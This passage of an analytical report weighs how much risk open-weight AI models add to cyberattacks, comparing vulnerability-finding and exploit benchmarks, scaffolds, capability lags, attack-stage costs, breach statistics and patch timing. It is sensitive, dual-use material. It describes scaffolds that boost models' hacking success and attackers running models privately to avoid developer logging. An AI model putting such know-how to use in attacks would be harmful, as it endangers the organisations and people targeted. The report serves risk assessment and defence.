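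AISLE answered with a second test in which nobody chose the code. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that sends every file in a program to a cheap model. The model writes a short briefing on each file, then searches the file for flaws. The scanner then rechecks each finding over several more rounds and discards the weak ones.

Fort first tried the scanner on the 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw. Three open-weight models were included in both of his tests on this flaw, and the table shows how many runs out of three each model got right.

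| Model | Function supplied: flaw found | Function supplied: corrected code passed | Whole file: flaw found | Whole file: corrected code passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When given the whole file, two of the models missed the flaw in some runs, but the extra rounds of questioning removed most of the false alarms. This supports Fort's view that a scaffold can make up for a weak model. The improvement is somewhat uncertain, because he counted a corrected file as passed if no finding concerned this flaw, even if the model raised other false alarms in the same file.

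Fort then ran the scanner on the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own checks. AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings with stronger coding assistants. Some were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one in the same component as the bug Mythos Preview found. Another, a memory error about 26 years old, was still pending with FreeBSD's security team when Fort wrote. The whole project, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in model fees.

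This is much better evidence than the first test. It shows that a cheap model, with no one pointing it to the flawed code, can find real flaws in software that experts have examined for decades. But the $100 leaves out the time of the specialists who designed the scanner and reviewed its results, so it is not comparable with the $20,000 that Anthropic spent on its OpenBSD runs. The scan also cannot show what share of the kernel's flaws the small model missed, because nobody knows how many there are. Fort's test on the encryption library OpenSSL suggests that the share is large, since the simple scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE's full system had found there.

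In a later comparison based on public records, Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* reports that AISLE and Anthropic each received credit for three vulnerabilities in the same FreeBSD release cycle, and that AISLE received credit for five in OpenSSL's April release, compared with Anthropic's one. These figures reflect AISLE's full system used by its own experts, and they omit both companies' spending and failed searches. They are relevant to a baseline for skilled, well-funded attackers but provide little evidence of what a beginner can do with a downloaded model.

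### How much of the score comes from the scaffold

Semgrep, which sells software for finding flaws in code, tried to separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Its test covers one type of flaw, in which a website checks that a visitor has logged in but not that the requested record belongs to them. Such flaws are hard to spot because they come from a missing check, not from code that looks dangerous.

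Semgrep scores each system by F1, which combines precision P, the share of reported flaws that are real, with recall R, the share of real flaws that the system reports:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A system that correctly reports one of twenty flaws and makes no false reports has perfect precision but an F1 of about 10 percent.

Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reports that in June, GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent with a general scaffold and a prompt that explained what to look for. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored 37 percent in its best configuration, with Opus 4.6, and 28 percent with newer Claude models. Semgrep also gives a single figure of 32 percent for Claude Code, roughly the average of the two. Semgrep ran the Claude and GLM models in different general scaffolds and warned that this was not a clean comparison of the models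 themselves.

The scaffold made a larger difference. Semgrep's scaffold lists the places where a visitor can request data and directs the model to each of them. With it, Opus 4.8 rose from 28 to 53 percent and GPT-5.5 from 20 to 61 percent. Without it, all the models fell between 17 and 39 percent. Semgrep, which sells the scaffold, concluded that the scaffold matters more than the model, and its numbers support that. Two independent tests also support this conclusion. Iozzo, in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, found that open-weight models trailed Opus on harder programs and that a good scaffold closed most of the gap. SRLabs, a security consultancy, got a small model on a laptop to produce about as many findings as much larger models, but only with the right scaffold. The number of findings does not show how many were correct.

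The title of Semgrep's post suggests a stronger result than the test supports. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos on targeted tasks and cited Semgrep's benchmark as part of the evidence, although Semgrep had not tested Mythos Preview.

The two-point lead over Claude also did not last. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) describes another run in August, in which GLM-5.2 scored 26.8 percent, 12 points lower than in June. GLM-5.3 scored 23.8 percent, and Semgrep could not tell whether it was worse than GLM-5.2 or whether the difference was due to chance. The newer Claude Opus 5 scored 65.6 percent, more than the June models had scored even with Semgrep's scaffold. A scaffold can temporarily make up for a weaker model, but a better model released later may depend less on one.

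Recall also affects how the costs compare. GLM-5.3 cost 15 cents for each real flaw it found and Opus 5 cost 44 cents, but GLM-5.3 found only 14 percent of the flaws, while Opus 5 found 59 percent. The cheaper model may be good enough for an attacker who needs only one way in, but it would poorly serve a defender who wants to close every hole.

Repeated scans do not always find flaws that a single scan missed. In July, Semgrep scanned its most difficult program five times with each of several models. A single scan by the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found 16 percent of the 27 known flaws on average, against 14 percent for Opus 4.8. Over all five scans, Kimi found 26 percent, but Opus found only 15 percent because it kept reporting the same flaws. A tester who ran only one scan would have judged the two models equal. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) reports that every general-purpose model missed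 the same 19 flaws in all five scans. Semgrep left false alarms out of this comparison, so Kimi may have also raised more of them.

### Improving a weak baseline

Attackers can also improve the models they already have. Wei, in *The "Bubble" of Risk*, summarises a Princeton study that tested an AI agent on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. The researchers raised the agent's success rate by more than 40 percent over its starting level, using eight hours of computing on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, at a cost of less than $36.

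Their methods were simple. They let the agent retry, gave it more steps, rewrote its instructions after failures, trained the model on its own successful attempts and reorganised the agent's workflow. Rewriting the instructions showed the most potential. Hacking is well suited to this kind of improvement because success is obvious, so the attacker needs no expert to grade each attempt.

A test that leaves the baseline model unmodified can therefore exaggerate what a release adds. Suppose a new model solves 60 percent of a set of tasks and the best existing open-weight model solves 40 percent, so the new model seems to add 20 percentage points. If a cheap adjustment raises the existing model's success rate by a relative 40 percent, to 56 percent, the difference shrinks to 4 points. But attackers could adjust the new model too, and if that raised its success rate to 75 percent, the difference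 would be 19 points. Testers therefore have to spend the same effort adjusting both models, which OpenAI's researchers could not do when they compared gpt-oss with its rivals.

The Princeton result may not carry over to stronger models or harder tasks. Retrying works best where failed attempts have no lasting effects, and the researchers found that the gains differed a lot between exercises where the effects of earlier actions persist and those where they do not. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models it tested, and expects its results to slightly understate what those models can do.

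### Exploits and long attacks

The gap was much wider when testers asked for complete exploits. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that corrects it, so it does not have to find the flaw itself. For each flaw, it can reach up to 16 milestones, from triggering the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants. Its score is the share of milestones it reaches.

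Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview beat every other model it evaluated on this benchmark and two similar ones. Mythos Preview was also far ahead when CAISI ran the benchmark itself. It scored 57.2 percent, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5, 38.1 for Opus 4.8 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, with margins of error of about one point, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). To avoid handicapping GLM-5.2, the open-weight model, CAISI hosted it on its own servers, in the version that Z.ai seems to offer its users, and reproduced some of Z.ai's published results to check for set-up errors.

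*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, scored 32 percent in a joint test by the British and American institutes, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. Because the score is an average that gives partial credit, the eight-point improvement does not show that Kimi K3 is more useful to an attacker who needs a finished exploit. Kimi K3 reached the final milestone on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on 20 on average.

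The gap was similar on long attacks. On the 32-step corporate network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. Kimi K3 still trailed Mythos Preview, which in April averaged 22 steps and completed the attack three times.

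Small differences in reliability per step become large over a long attack. If every step must succeed, a model that succeeds at each step 98 percent of the time completes a 32-step attack in 52 percent of attempts, while a model at 95 percent does so in only 19 percent. So a model that looks nearly as good on single tasks can fall far behind on a whole attack. It may also fall behind because of a problem that a scaffold could fix. AISI notes that the point where a model stalls does not show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

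In a more recent test by Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment. The Straits Times notes that the two tests were not identical, so the scores show only roughly how far apart the models are. Still, differences between the scenarios probably do not explain all of such a large gap.

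### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

The main evidence that an open-weight model has caught up with Mythos Preview at writing exploits comes from Anthropic. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts at ExploitBench's V8 flaws, a success rate of 12.2 percent, compared with 13.7 percent for Mythos Preview.

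Chance alone could easily produce a difference of this size. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error on the 1.5-point difference would be about 4.6 points either way. The real margin is probably wider, because the 410 attempts were spread over 41 flaws, about ten each, and attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together. The totals also do not show how many different flaws each model exploited. Fifty successes could come from five easy flaws or from thirty varied ones, and a model that exploited the thirty would be much more useful to an attacker.

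Anthropic's other results come from harder or less controlled tests. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks from Anthropic's internal exploit benchmark, where GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 percent. Researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page.

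A smaller version of the model, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two known flaws, one of them a recently disclosed Chrome vulnerability, into a working exploit. This took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. That price covers only the use of the model. It excludes the time of the person, who was working with Anthropic's researchers, and the work of finding the flaws, which were already public. A single success also does not show how often the method works, which an attacker would need to know to estimate the cost of another exploit.

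Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its decision to hold back Mythos Preview looks wiser if a free model with the same abilities turns out to be dangerous. But a company has little commercial reason to announce that a free rival nearly equals one of its restricted models. Independent tests support part of Anthropic's claim. CAISI and Irregular both found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open-weight model they had tested for hacking, but well behind the best closed models of the time. These results are consistent with the claim, because the best closed models had improved a good deal since April.

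GLM-5.3's progress was also uneven. Z.ai said that the largest gains were in exploitation, while Semgrep found no gain in detecting missing access checks. In April, the open-weight models in AISLE's test had looked strong at recognising flaws but unproven at exploiting them. A single score for open-weight models would have obscured both the weakness in April and the change by September.

### Turning the gap into months

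The formula for marginal risk in the previous section uses the lag L in months. AISI converts test scores into a lag by finding a closed model that performs about as well as the open-weight one and subtracting the release dates. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, from February, so the lag was four months. On longer attacks against simulated networks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which makes the lag almost seven months. AISI trusts the longer figure less because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks to test on. In earlier tests of models from January to September 2025, AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

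CAISI combines several benchmarks into one ability score, using a method similar to the ratings of chess players. In the simplest version of such a method, each task also has a difficulty on the same scale:

odds of solving the task = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A model 400 points stronger has ten times the odds of solving any given task. If the weaker model solves a task 20 percent of the time, its odds are 1 to 4, so the stronger model's odds are 10 to 4, a 71 percent chance. Analysts can plot the best closed models' scores over time to see when they passed the open-weight model's score. Kimi K3's score is less certain than the others because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

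| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model or group it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined score | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, as reported by The Straits Times | Leading US models | About 4 months |
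| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic, complete exploits on ExploitBench | Mythos Preview | Almost 5 months |

The last figure is the time from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April to the end of August, when Z.ai was due to publish the weights after a two-week delay.

The gap in ability between the best closed models and open-weight models can grow even as the lag in months shrinks. Suppose the best closed models gained 20 points a month in 2025 and the open-weight models were eight months behind, which made the gap 160 points. If the closed models gained 50 points a month in 2026 and the lag fell to five months, the gap grew to 250 points. These rates are invented, but the best models did improve unusually fast in the spring of 2026. Someone who looks only at the lag could conclude that a new closed model adds less than it used to when it actually adds more.

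Most of these lags also compare open-weight models with past levels of capability. In June, GLM-5.2 was four months behind in the sense that it had reached February's level. A developer deciding in April whether to release Mythos Preview needed to know how long open-weight models would take to match it, which was a much larger step. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models had kept following the trend four to seven months behind, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match it. In May, Cheng and colleagues forecast 6 to 12 months.

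On ExploitBench, it took almost five months. Either open-weight models began improving faster after April, or this one benchmark makes GLM-5.3 look closer to Mythos Preview than it is. CAISI's estimate supports the first explanation, since four months before August is also April. But the lag can be longer for other parts of an attack. In late July, three and a half months after Anthropic's announcement, the strongest open-weight model the two institutes had tested still could not match Mythos Preview on the corporate network.

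## Finding the stage that limits real attacks

A new model leads to more successful attacks only if it helps with whatever was holding attackers back. A gain in writing exploits may matter more or less than a gain in carrying out long attacks, depending on where real attackers lose time, run short of skilled people or fail.

For everyday crime, the evidence mostly supports the common argument against alarm about Mythos Preview, that criminals have always had enough ways to break into systems, so a better bug finder changes little for them. The argument is unreliable for some of the most damaging attacks.

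### From choosing a target to collecting the money

An attacker first chooses a target and learns what software it runs and who works there. This takes little effort for criminals who scan the internet for any exposed machine, but a tailored attack requires a lot of reading. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) counts gathering information among the main obstacles to phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to get a password or install malware. Language models reduce the effort of reading and summarising, so attackers can tailor messages to people who previously would not have been worth that effort.

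The attacker then has to get in, usually by exploiting a vulnerability, logging in with stolen credentials or tricking someone. Exploiting a vulnerability takes technical skill, while tricking a company's help desk by phone takes a persuasive caller who can improvise and who can handle only one conversation at a time. AI can make both easier, but through different capabilities, and a benchmark of browser exploits measures only the technical ones.

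The first machine an attacker reaches rarely holds anything valuable. Moving from there to more important machines is called lateral movement, and it usually requires finding more passwords and gaining wider permissions. Every network is different, so the work takes time and skilled people. AISI's 32-step test measures how well an AI agent can do this work, but an agent that gets stuck halfway can still save a human attacker hours.

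Attackers have to avoid detection throughout the attack, so they disguise their malware and use the victim's own administrative tools, which look less suspicious. AI can help them rewrite code that security software would recognise. Whether AI helps on a well-monitored network is less clear, because an agent that works by trial and error may set off alarms.

The next stage is the theft or damage. Copying files is fast, but finding the valuable ones among millions is slow. Rodriguez and colleagues report that attackers already use AI to pick out sensitive documents. Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to restore them, so they also have to stop the victim from recovering the files from a backup. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes gangs that hunt for backup systems and delete their contents before demanding payment.

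Finally, criminals have to get paid, though spies and saboteurs do not. In the data behind Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026), 69 percent of ransomware victims did not pay, so a gang needs more than three victims for each payment. The median payment was $139,875, down from $150,000 a year earlier. The gang must then launder the money through accounts and intermediaries, and any intermediary may cheat it or attract the police. A model can write the threats and negotiate, but it cannot do much about a victim with good backups or a bank that freezes an account.

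### How intrusions begin

Two annual reports count how often attackers use each method of breaking into systems. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, using data from almost a hundred contributors. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* covers attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025.

| First known way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
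|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Deception in a live conversation | 6% | 11% (by phone) |

The reports agree closely on exploits, which are the most common way in but account for less than a third of intrusions. They differ more on the other categories, partly because they define them differently. Mandiant also has a separate category, at 10 percent, for cases in which another group had already broken in. That group could have used any of the methods in the table.

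The share of exploits in Verizon's data rose from 20 to 31 percent in one year, while the share of stolen credentials fell from 22 to 13 percent. Part of that fall occurred because Verizon began counting live deception separately. Without that change, stolen credentials would have been at 16 percent. Verizon also began collecting more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. This may explain some of the rise in exploits, because attackers in such a campaign can use one flaw against hundreds of victims.

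In manufacturing, 38 percent of breaches began with an exploit, compared with 20 percent in healthcare, so a model that is good at writing exploits would probably change the threat more for a factory than for a hospital.

Attackers use only a small fraction of the flaws available to them. Just Security put the historical share at 5 to 6 percent of known vulnerabilities. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses a stricter count, and its list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack had 1,526 entries in February 2026. Verizon reports that 991 of these showed some attack activity over the previous 12 months. Attackers used nearly half of those 991 almost every day, and about 80 percent of that half had been on public record since before 2024.

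Many attackers succeed by exploiting old flaws that their victims have not patched, so they do not badly need a new zero-day. But the fraction of flaws they exploit could change. Verizon suggests that attackers can develop exploits and scan for only a limited number of flaws at once, and warns that AI could remove this limit. If it does, the main effect for these attackers may be that they exploit more known flaws.

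### What these figures miss

The shares cover only the first known step of each breach, and attackers often combine methods. In Verizon's data, stolen credentials started 13 percent of breaches but were used at some point in 39 percent. A company that looked only at the first figure would badly underestimate the importance of passwords.

Espionage is also harder to count than extortion because spies try to stay hidden, while a ransomware gang has to reveal itself to get paid. In 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the attack from the attacker. The median time between break-in and detection was 122 days for espionage, compared with 14 days across all of Mandiant's cases.

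Late discovery can also hide how an attack began, because the logs that recorded it are often gone by then. Intruders who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for 393 days on average, while many organisations delete their logs after 90. Mandiant's percentages include only cases in which investigators could identify how the intruders got in, so they often leave out such intrusions.

Verizon's data excludes breaches that nobody detects. Exploits account for 31 of every 100 breaches in the data. Nobody knows how many go undetected, but suppose, for illustration, that there are 25 for every 100 recorded. If all 25 began with an exploit, the true share would be 56 out of 125, or 45 percent. If none did, it would be 25 percent.

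The percentages also give every breach equal weight, so the theft of a government's secrets counts the same as the theft of a small shop's customer list. Scams against individuals, a large part of cybercrime, barely appear in statistics about breaches of organisations.

Both datasets end before Mythos Preview and the strongest open-weight models appeared. Mandiant did not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. The data can therefore show how attackers worked before the 2026 models, but not what those models have changed.

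### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a gang puts 100 hours of work into each successful attack and spends 10 of them finding a way in. A model that made this stage ten times faster would cut the total to 91 hours, so the gang could complete about 10 percent more attacks in the same time. Even if finding a way in took no time, the gain would be only about 11 percent. A model that doubled the speed of every stage would cut the total to 50 hours and double the number of attacks.

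In general, if a stage takes a share p of the work and a model makes it s times faster, the number of attacks is multiplied by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to predict how much faster a program will run when they speed up one part of it.

A similar calculation applies to how attackers get in. If one intrusion in five starts with an exploit, doubling those intrusions adds 20 percent to the total. Verizon and Mandiant report shares of just over 30 percent, so doubling would add that much instead.

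That second calculation assumes that attackers can handle all the extra victims. A crew already at its limit of 100 victims a month may replace some of those it reached through stolen passwords with others it reached through exploits. The number of attacks then stays the same, though the crew may pick richer victims.

An hour of work at one stage of an attack is also not equivalent to an hour at another when different groups do the work. Some groups break into as many organisations as they can, for example with malicious adverts or fake browser updates, and then sell or hand over the access. According to Mandiant, 30 percent of ransomware cases in 2025 started with access that another group had gained. The median time between the first break-in and the second group getting access fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant thinks this is because the groups now coordinate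 directly, and the first often installs the second's tools during the break-in.

When different specialists handle each stage of an attack, the group with the least capacity limits how many attacks are completed. Suppose that each month access groups can supply 200 footholds, the crews who work through networks can handle 50, and the people who negotiate and launder the money can handle 80. Only 50 attacks can be completed. Doubling the supply of footholds to 400 would not change that total, but doubling the crews' capacity to 100 would raise it by 60 percent to 80, the most the negotiators can handle.

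These numbers are invented, and nobody has published good ones for the criminal economy as a whole. Fast hand-offs don't prove that footholds are plentiful, since scarce goods can also change hands quickly. But any estimate of marginal risk has to assume something about how scarce footholds are. An analyst who multiplies the number of new exploits by the average loss per attack assumes that every group further down the chain has time to spare.

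### Google DeepMind's price list for attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind used evidence about real attacks to look for the stages that take a lot of time, money or expertise. They argue that AI is most dangerous where it sharply reduces those requirements. Their method, which they compare to the way statisticians measure inflation, is to choose a basket of typical attacks, estimate the requirements of each stage, and update the estimates as models improve.

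The researchers analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past breaches. From these they chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware, zero-day attacks and two common ways of attacking websites.

To estimate the costs, the researchers asked ten security experts at Google how much work it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry, the SolarWinds espionage campaign and the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. The experts had to assume that a Google security specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. The researchers then converted the time into money at $500,000 a year. They counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10 percent of the total resources.

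| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Preparing the malicious code | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivering it | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploiting the vulnerability | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installing a lasting foothold | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Controlling it remotely | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
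| Achieving the goal, such as theft or damage | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

SolarWinds distorts the last row. Without it, the final stage takes 11 percent of the cost and averages $16,500.

These results support both sides of the argument. Preparing the malicious code was a bottleneck in 9 of the 13 attacks and had the largest average share of the cost, and it includes the sort of work Mythos Preview excelled at. By the formula above, making it ten times cheaper would allow about 48 percent more attacks for the same money, compared with 10 percent in the gang example. But the table lists 34 bottlenecks across the 13 attacks, an average of about 2.6 per attack. Making all the other stages ten times cheaper instead would allow about 136 percent more attacks.

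The definition of a bottleneck is also loose. A stage that takes 10 percent of the cost qualifies, although removing it entirely would raise output by only 11 percent. Preparing the code includes writing malware as well as exploits, so a better exploit writer would save only part of the 36 percent.

The 13 attacks are not typical either. Rodriguez and colleagues chose them because they had, or could have had, exceptionally serious effects. A gang that uses a purchased password to break into a dentist's office does not spend $206,700 on code. The experts also knew exactly what the attackers had done and that it had worked, so their estimates probably leave out much of the time the attackers spent on dead ends. If so, the estimates understate the cost of searching for an unknown flaw.

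The experts assumed that attackers had no AI, so their cost estimates are suited to estimating total uplift. To estimate the marginal risk of a new release, the analyst would have to estimate the costs again for attackers who already have the best available model. Suppose existing models have already made preparing the code ten times cheaper, so that it accounts for only about 5 percent of the remaining cost. A new model that made it ten times cheaper again would allow just 5 percent more attacks. The first model to remove a bottleneck can therefore add much more risk than a later one that improves the same skill by the same factor.

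Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges that covered the bottlenecks. The model could use up to 30 commands per challenge and solved 11, including 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40 percent on avoiding detection and related tasks, 30 percent on developing malware, 11 percent on gathering information and 6 percent on exploiting vulnerabilities. It often failed because it made small errors in commands or kept trying minor variations of an approach that was not working.

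The researchers concluded that models at the time mostly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. They also thought that other tests focused too much on exploits and too little on researching targets, avoiding detection and keeping access. The scores are now out of date. Exploitation was the model's weakest area in early 2025, but a year later it was where Mythos Preview made its clearest advance. The costs of each stage may still be more accurate than the scores, because those costs describe attacks carried out without any model.

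### A general agent or a bug finder

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that most of the criminal ecosystem "isn't bottlenecked by any one task". He divides cyberattacks into scams and other theft from individuals, ransomware against organisations, and state campaigns. A supporting economy supplies all three with stolen access, hacking tools and ways to move money. He thinks a general agent that speeds up many tasks matters more than one exceptionally good at finding zero-days.

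Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model widely regarded as able to do long tasks on its own. Attackers could already misuse closed models through fake accounts, but the developers kept logs that could later expose the attackers' methods and targets. Anyone with eight high-end AI chips can run GLM-5.2 privately. Saxe expects attackers to use such models to supervise teams of hacking agents, write custom malware, and keep up long fraudulent relationships with scam victims.

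The arithmetic supports him when the work is spread over many stages. In the 100-hour example, an agent that made every stage of the attack 1.5 times faster would increase output by 50 percent. That is five times the gain from a bug finder that made only the search for a way in ten times faster.

Evidence from Anthropic fits part of his argument. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The median account had used Claude for 16 different attack techniques, which shows that attackers wanted help with many tasks. Eighty percent of the accounts had used the coding tool Claude Code.

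But they used Claude mostly for preparation. About two-thirds of the 832 accounts had used it to develop malware, while only 54 had used it for lateral movement. This could mean that attackers didn't need help inside a network, that the models were not yet good enough, or that Claude refused. The sample cannot distinguish these explanations, and it leaves out attackers who used other models or whom Anthropic did not catch. Guru and colleagues did find a modest shift over the year towards work inside networks that attackers had already entered.

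They also found that the number of techniques an attacker used was a poor indicator of how dangerous the attacker was. The highest-risk actor in the data, a group that ran an espionage campaign, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. It stood out because it had built a scaffold in which Claude carried out many stages in sequence with little human direction. This supports Saxe's emphasis on whole operations, although it is a single case.

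There is also some evidence against Saxe's view. One of his readers asked why criminals had not taken up DeepSeek's V4 models, which were already powerful and open-weight. The reader guessed that large models are hard to run and that hosting companies may monitor their users. If so, a capable agent may not be enough, and a lack of private hosting could limit attackers until someone sells it. Saxe expects a black market in such services.

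His contrast between the two models is also less clear-cut than his title implies. Mythos Preview got twice as far as GLM-5.2 on AISI's corporate network, so it was the better general agent as well as the better bug finder. GLM-5.2 was more useful to criminals because they could get it and run it unobserved. Saxe also lists finding zero-days among the things such models offer attackers. His argument is a good reason not to judge a release by its bug-finding score alone, but it does not show that a general release of Mythos Preview would have added little risk.

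### When one exploit is enough

The case for general agents depends on every new victim requiring more work. In some attacks, one exploit can be reused against many victims with little extra work, and a model that writes better exploits can then matter more than one that helps with everything else. The hours in this table are invented.

| Attack | Hours on the exploit | Hours on everything else | More attacks if the exploit work is ten times faster | More attacks if everything else is ten times faster |
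|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ransomware attack | 10 | 90 | 10% | 426% |
| One flaw used against 100 organisations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 82% | 82% |
| Worm | 1,000 | 100 | 450% | 9% |

A worm is malware that spreads from machine to machine without human help. Each extra victim takes the attacker almost no effort, so nearly all the work goes into building the worm. Several of the 13 attacks that Google's experts examined were worms, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya. Worms suit saboteurs better than extortionists, because a gang cannot negotiate with thousands of victims at once. An attacker who only wants to cause damage can skip the last and slowest stages of ordinary cybercrime.

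Mass exploitation of one product is more common. The three vulnerabilities that Mandiant encountered most often in its 2025 investigations were all zero-days when attackers began using them. Two affected business software from SAP and Oracle, and the third affected Microsoft's SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents. Such systems are exposed to the internet and hold financial records or internal files, so an attacker who breaks into one may already be close to the data and have little need to move through the network.

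The attack on Oracle's software shows how this works as a business. From about August 2025, attackers broke into many organisations through a flaw that was probably still unknown and stole documents. In September they sent extortion emails under the name of CL0P, an established extortion brand. Mandiant links the campaign to a group that has repeatedly exploited widely used software in this way. The downloader that the attackers installed was the most common malware in Mandiant's investigations that year, although it appeared in only about 3 percent of them.

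For a group like this, the supply of good exploits plausibly limits how many campaigns it can run. It still has to sort the stolen documents and deal with the victims, so a general agent would help it too. An exploit can also quickly stop being scarce. At least four groups seem to have used the SAP flaw before SAP published a patch in April 2025, and Google's analysts tracked six more that used it afterwards.

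States are the other main exception. An intelligence agency may have enough people to work through a network and no need to collect a ransom. If its target has patched every known flaw and trained its employees well, the agency may need an exploit that nobody else knows about. Suppose it has the staff for 40 such operations a year but usable exploits for only 10. Doubling its exploits would double its operations, while an AI agent that saved its staff time would add none.

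Much state espionage is less demanding than this. Several suspected Chinese espionage groups used the SAP flaw only after the patch was out, and Mandiant finds that intruders who stay for more than a year often rely more on legitimate credentials than custom malware. The exception therefore applies mainly to well-defended targets, which are also the ones a government most wants to protect. An agency that can staff such operations may already have its own exploits and models. If so, a public release would add less to its operations than the doubling suggests.

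## Comparing the speed of exploits with the speed of patches

Many attackers break in through flaws that the software's maker has already patched, on machines whose owners have not installed the patch. For these attacks, a new model adds risk if it turns patches into exploits faster than attackers already could, or if it can build exploits from patches when earlier models could not. The resulting harm depends on how quickly defenders install the patches.

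### From discovery to installation

Someone who finds a possible flaw first has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, and check whether a fix already exists. They then report it privately to the software's maintainers. According to Anthropic, finders by convention keep the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one is released sooner.

The maintainers write and test a patch, which took two weeks on average for the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. The finished patch may then wait for the next scheduled release. Microsoft, for instance, releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Finally, users have to install the patch, and a company with thousands of machines usually tests it on a few of them first.

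Security researchers call a flaw with a published fix an N-day. Attackers can locate an N-day by comparing the program's old and new versions, a technique called patch diffing. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that AI is especially useful for this because the attacker has to read only the changed code and the maker's notes, while a search for a zero-day covers the whole program.

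The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and its installation on users' machines. In open-source software, this gap often starts before the fix is released. Mozilla keeps reports of security bugs closed until most Firefox users have the update, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025), but the corrected code is public. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) examined 18 Firefox fixes and found a median of 19 days between a fix becoming visible and its release. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

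### The queue of unrepaired flaws

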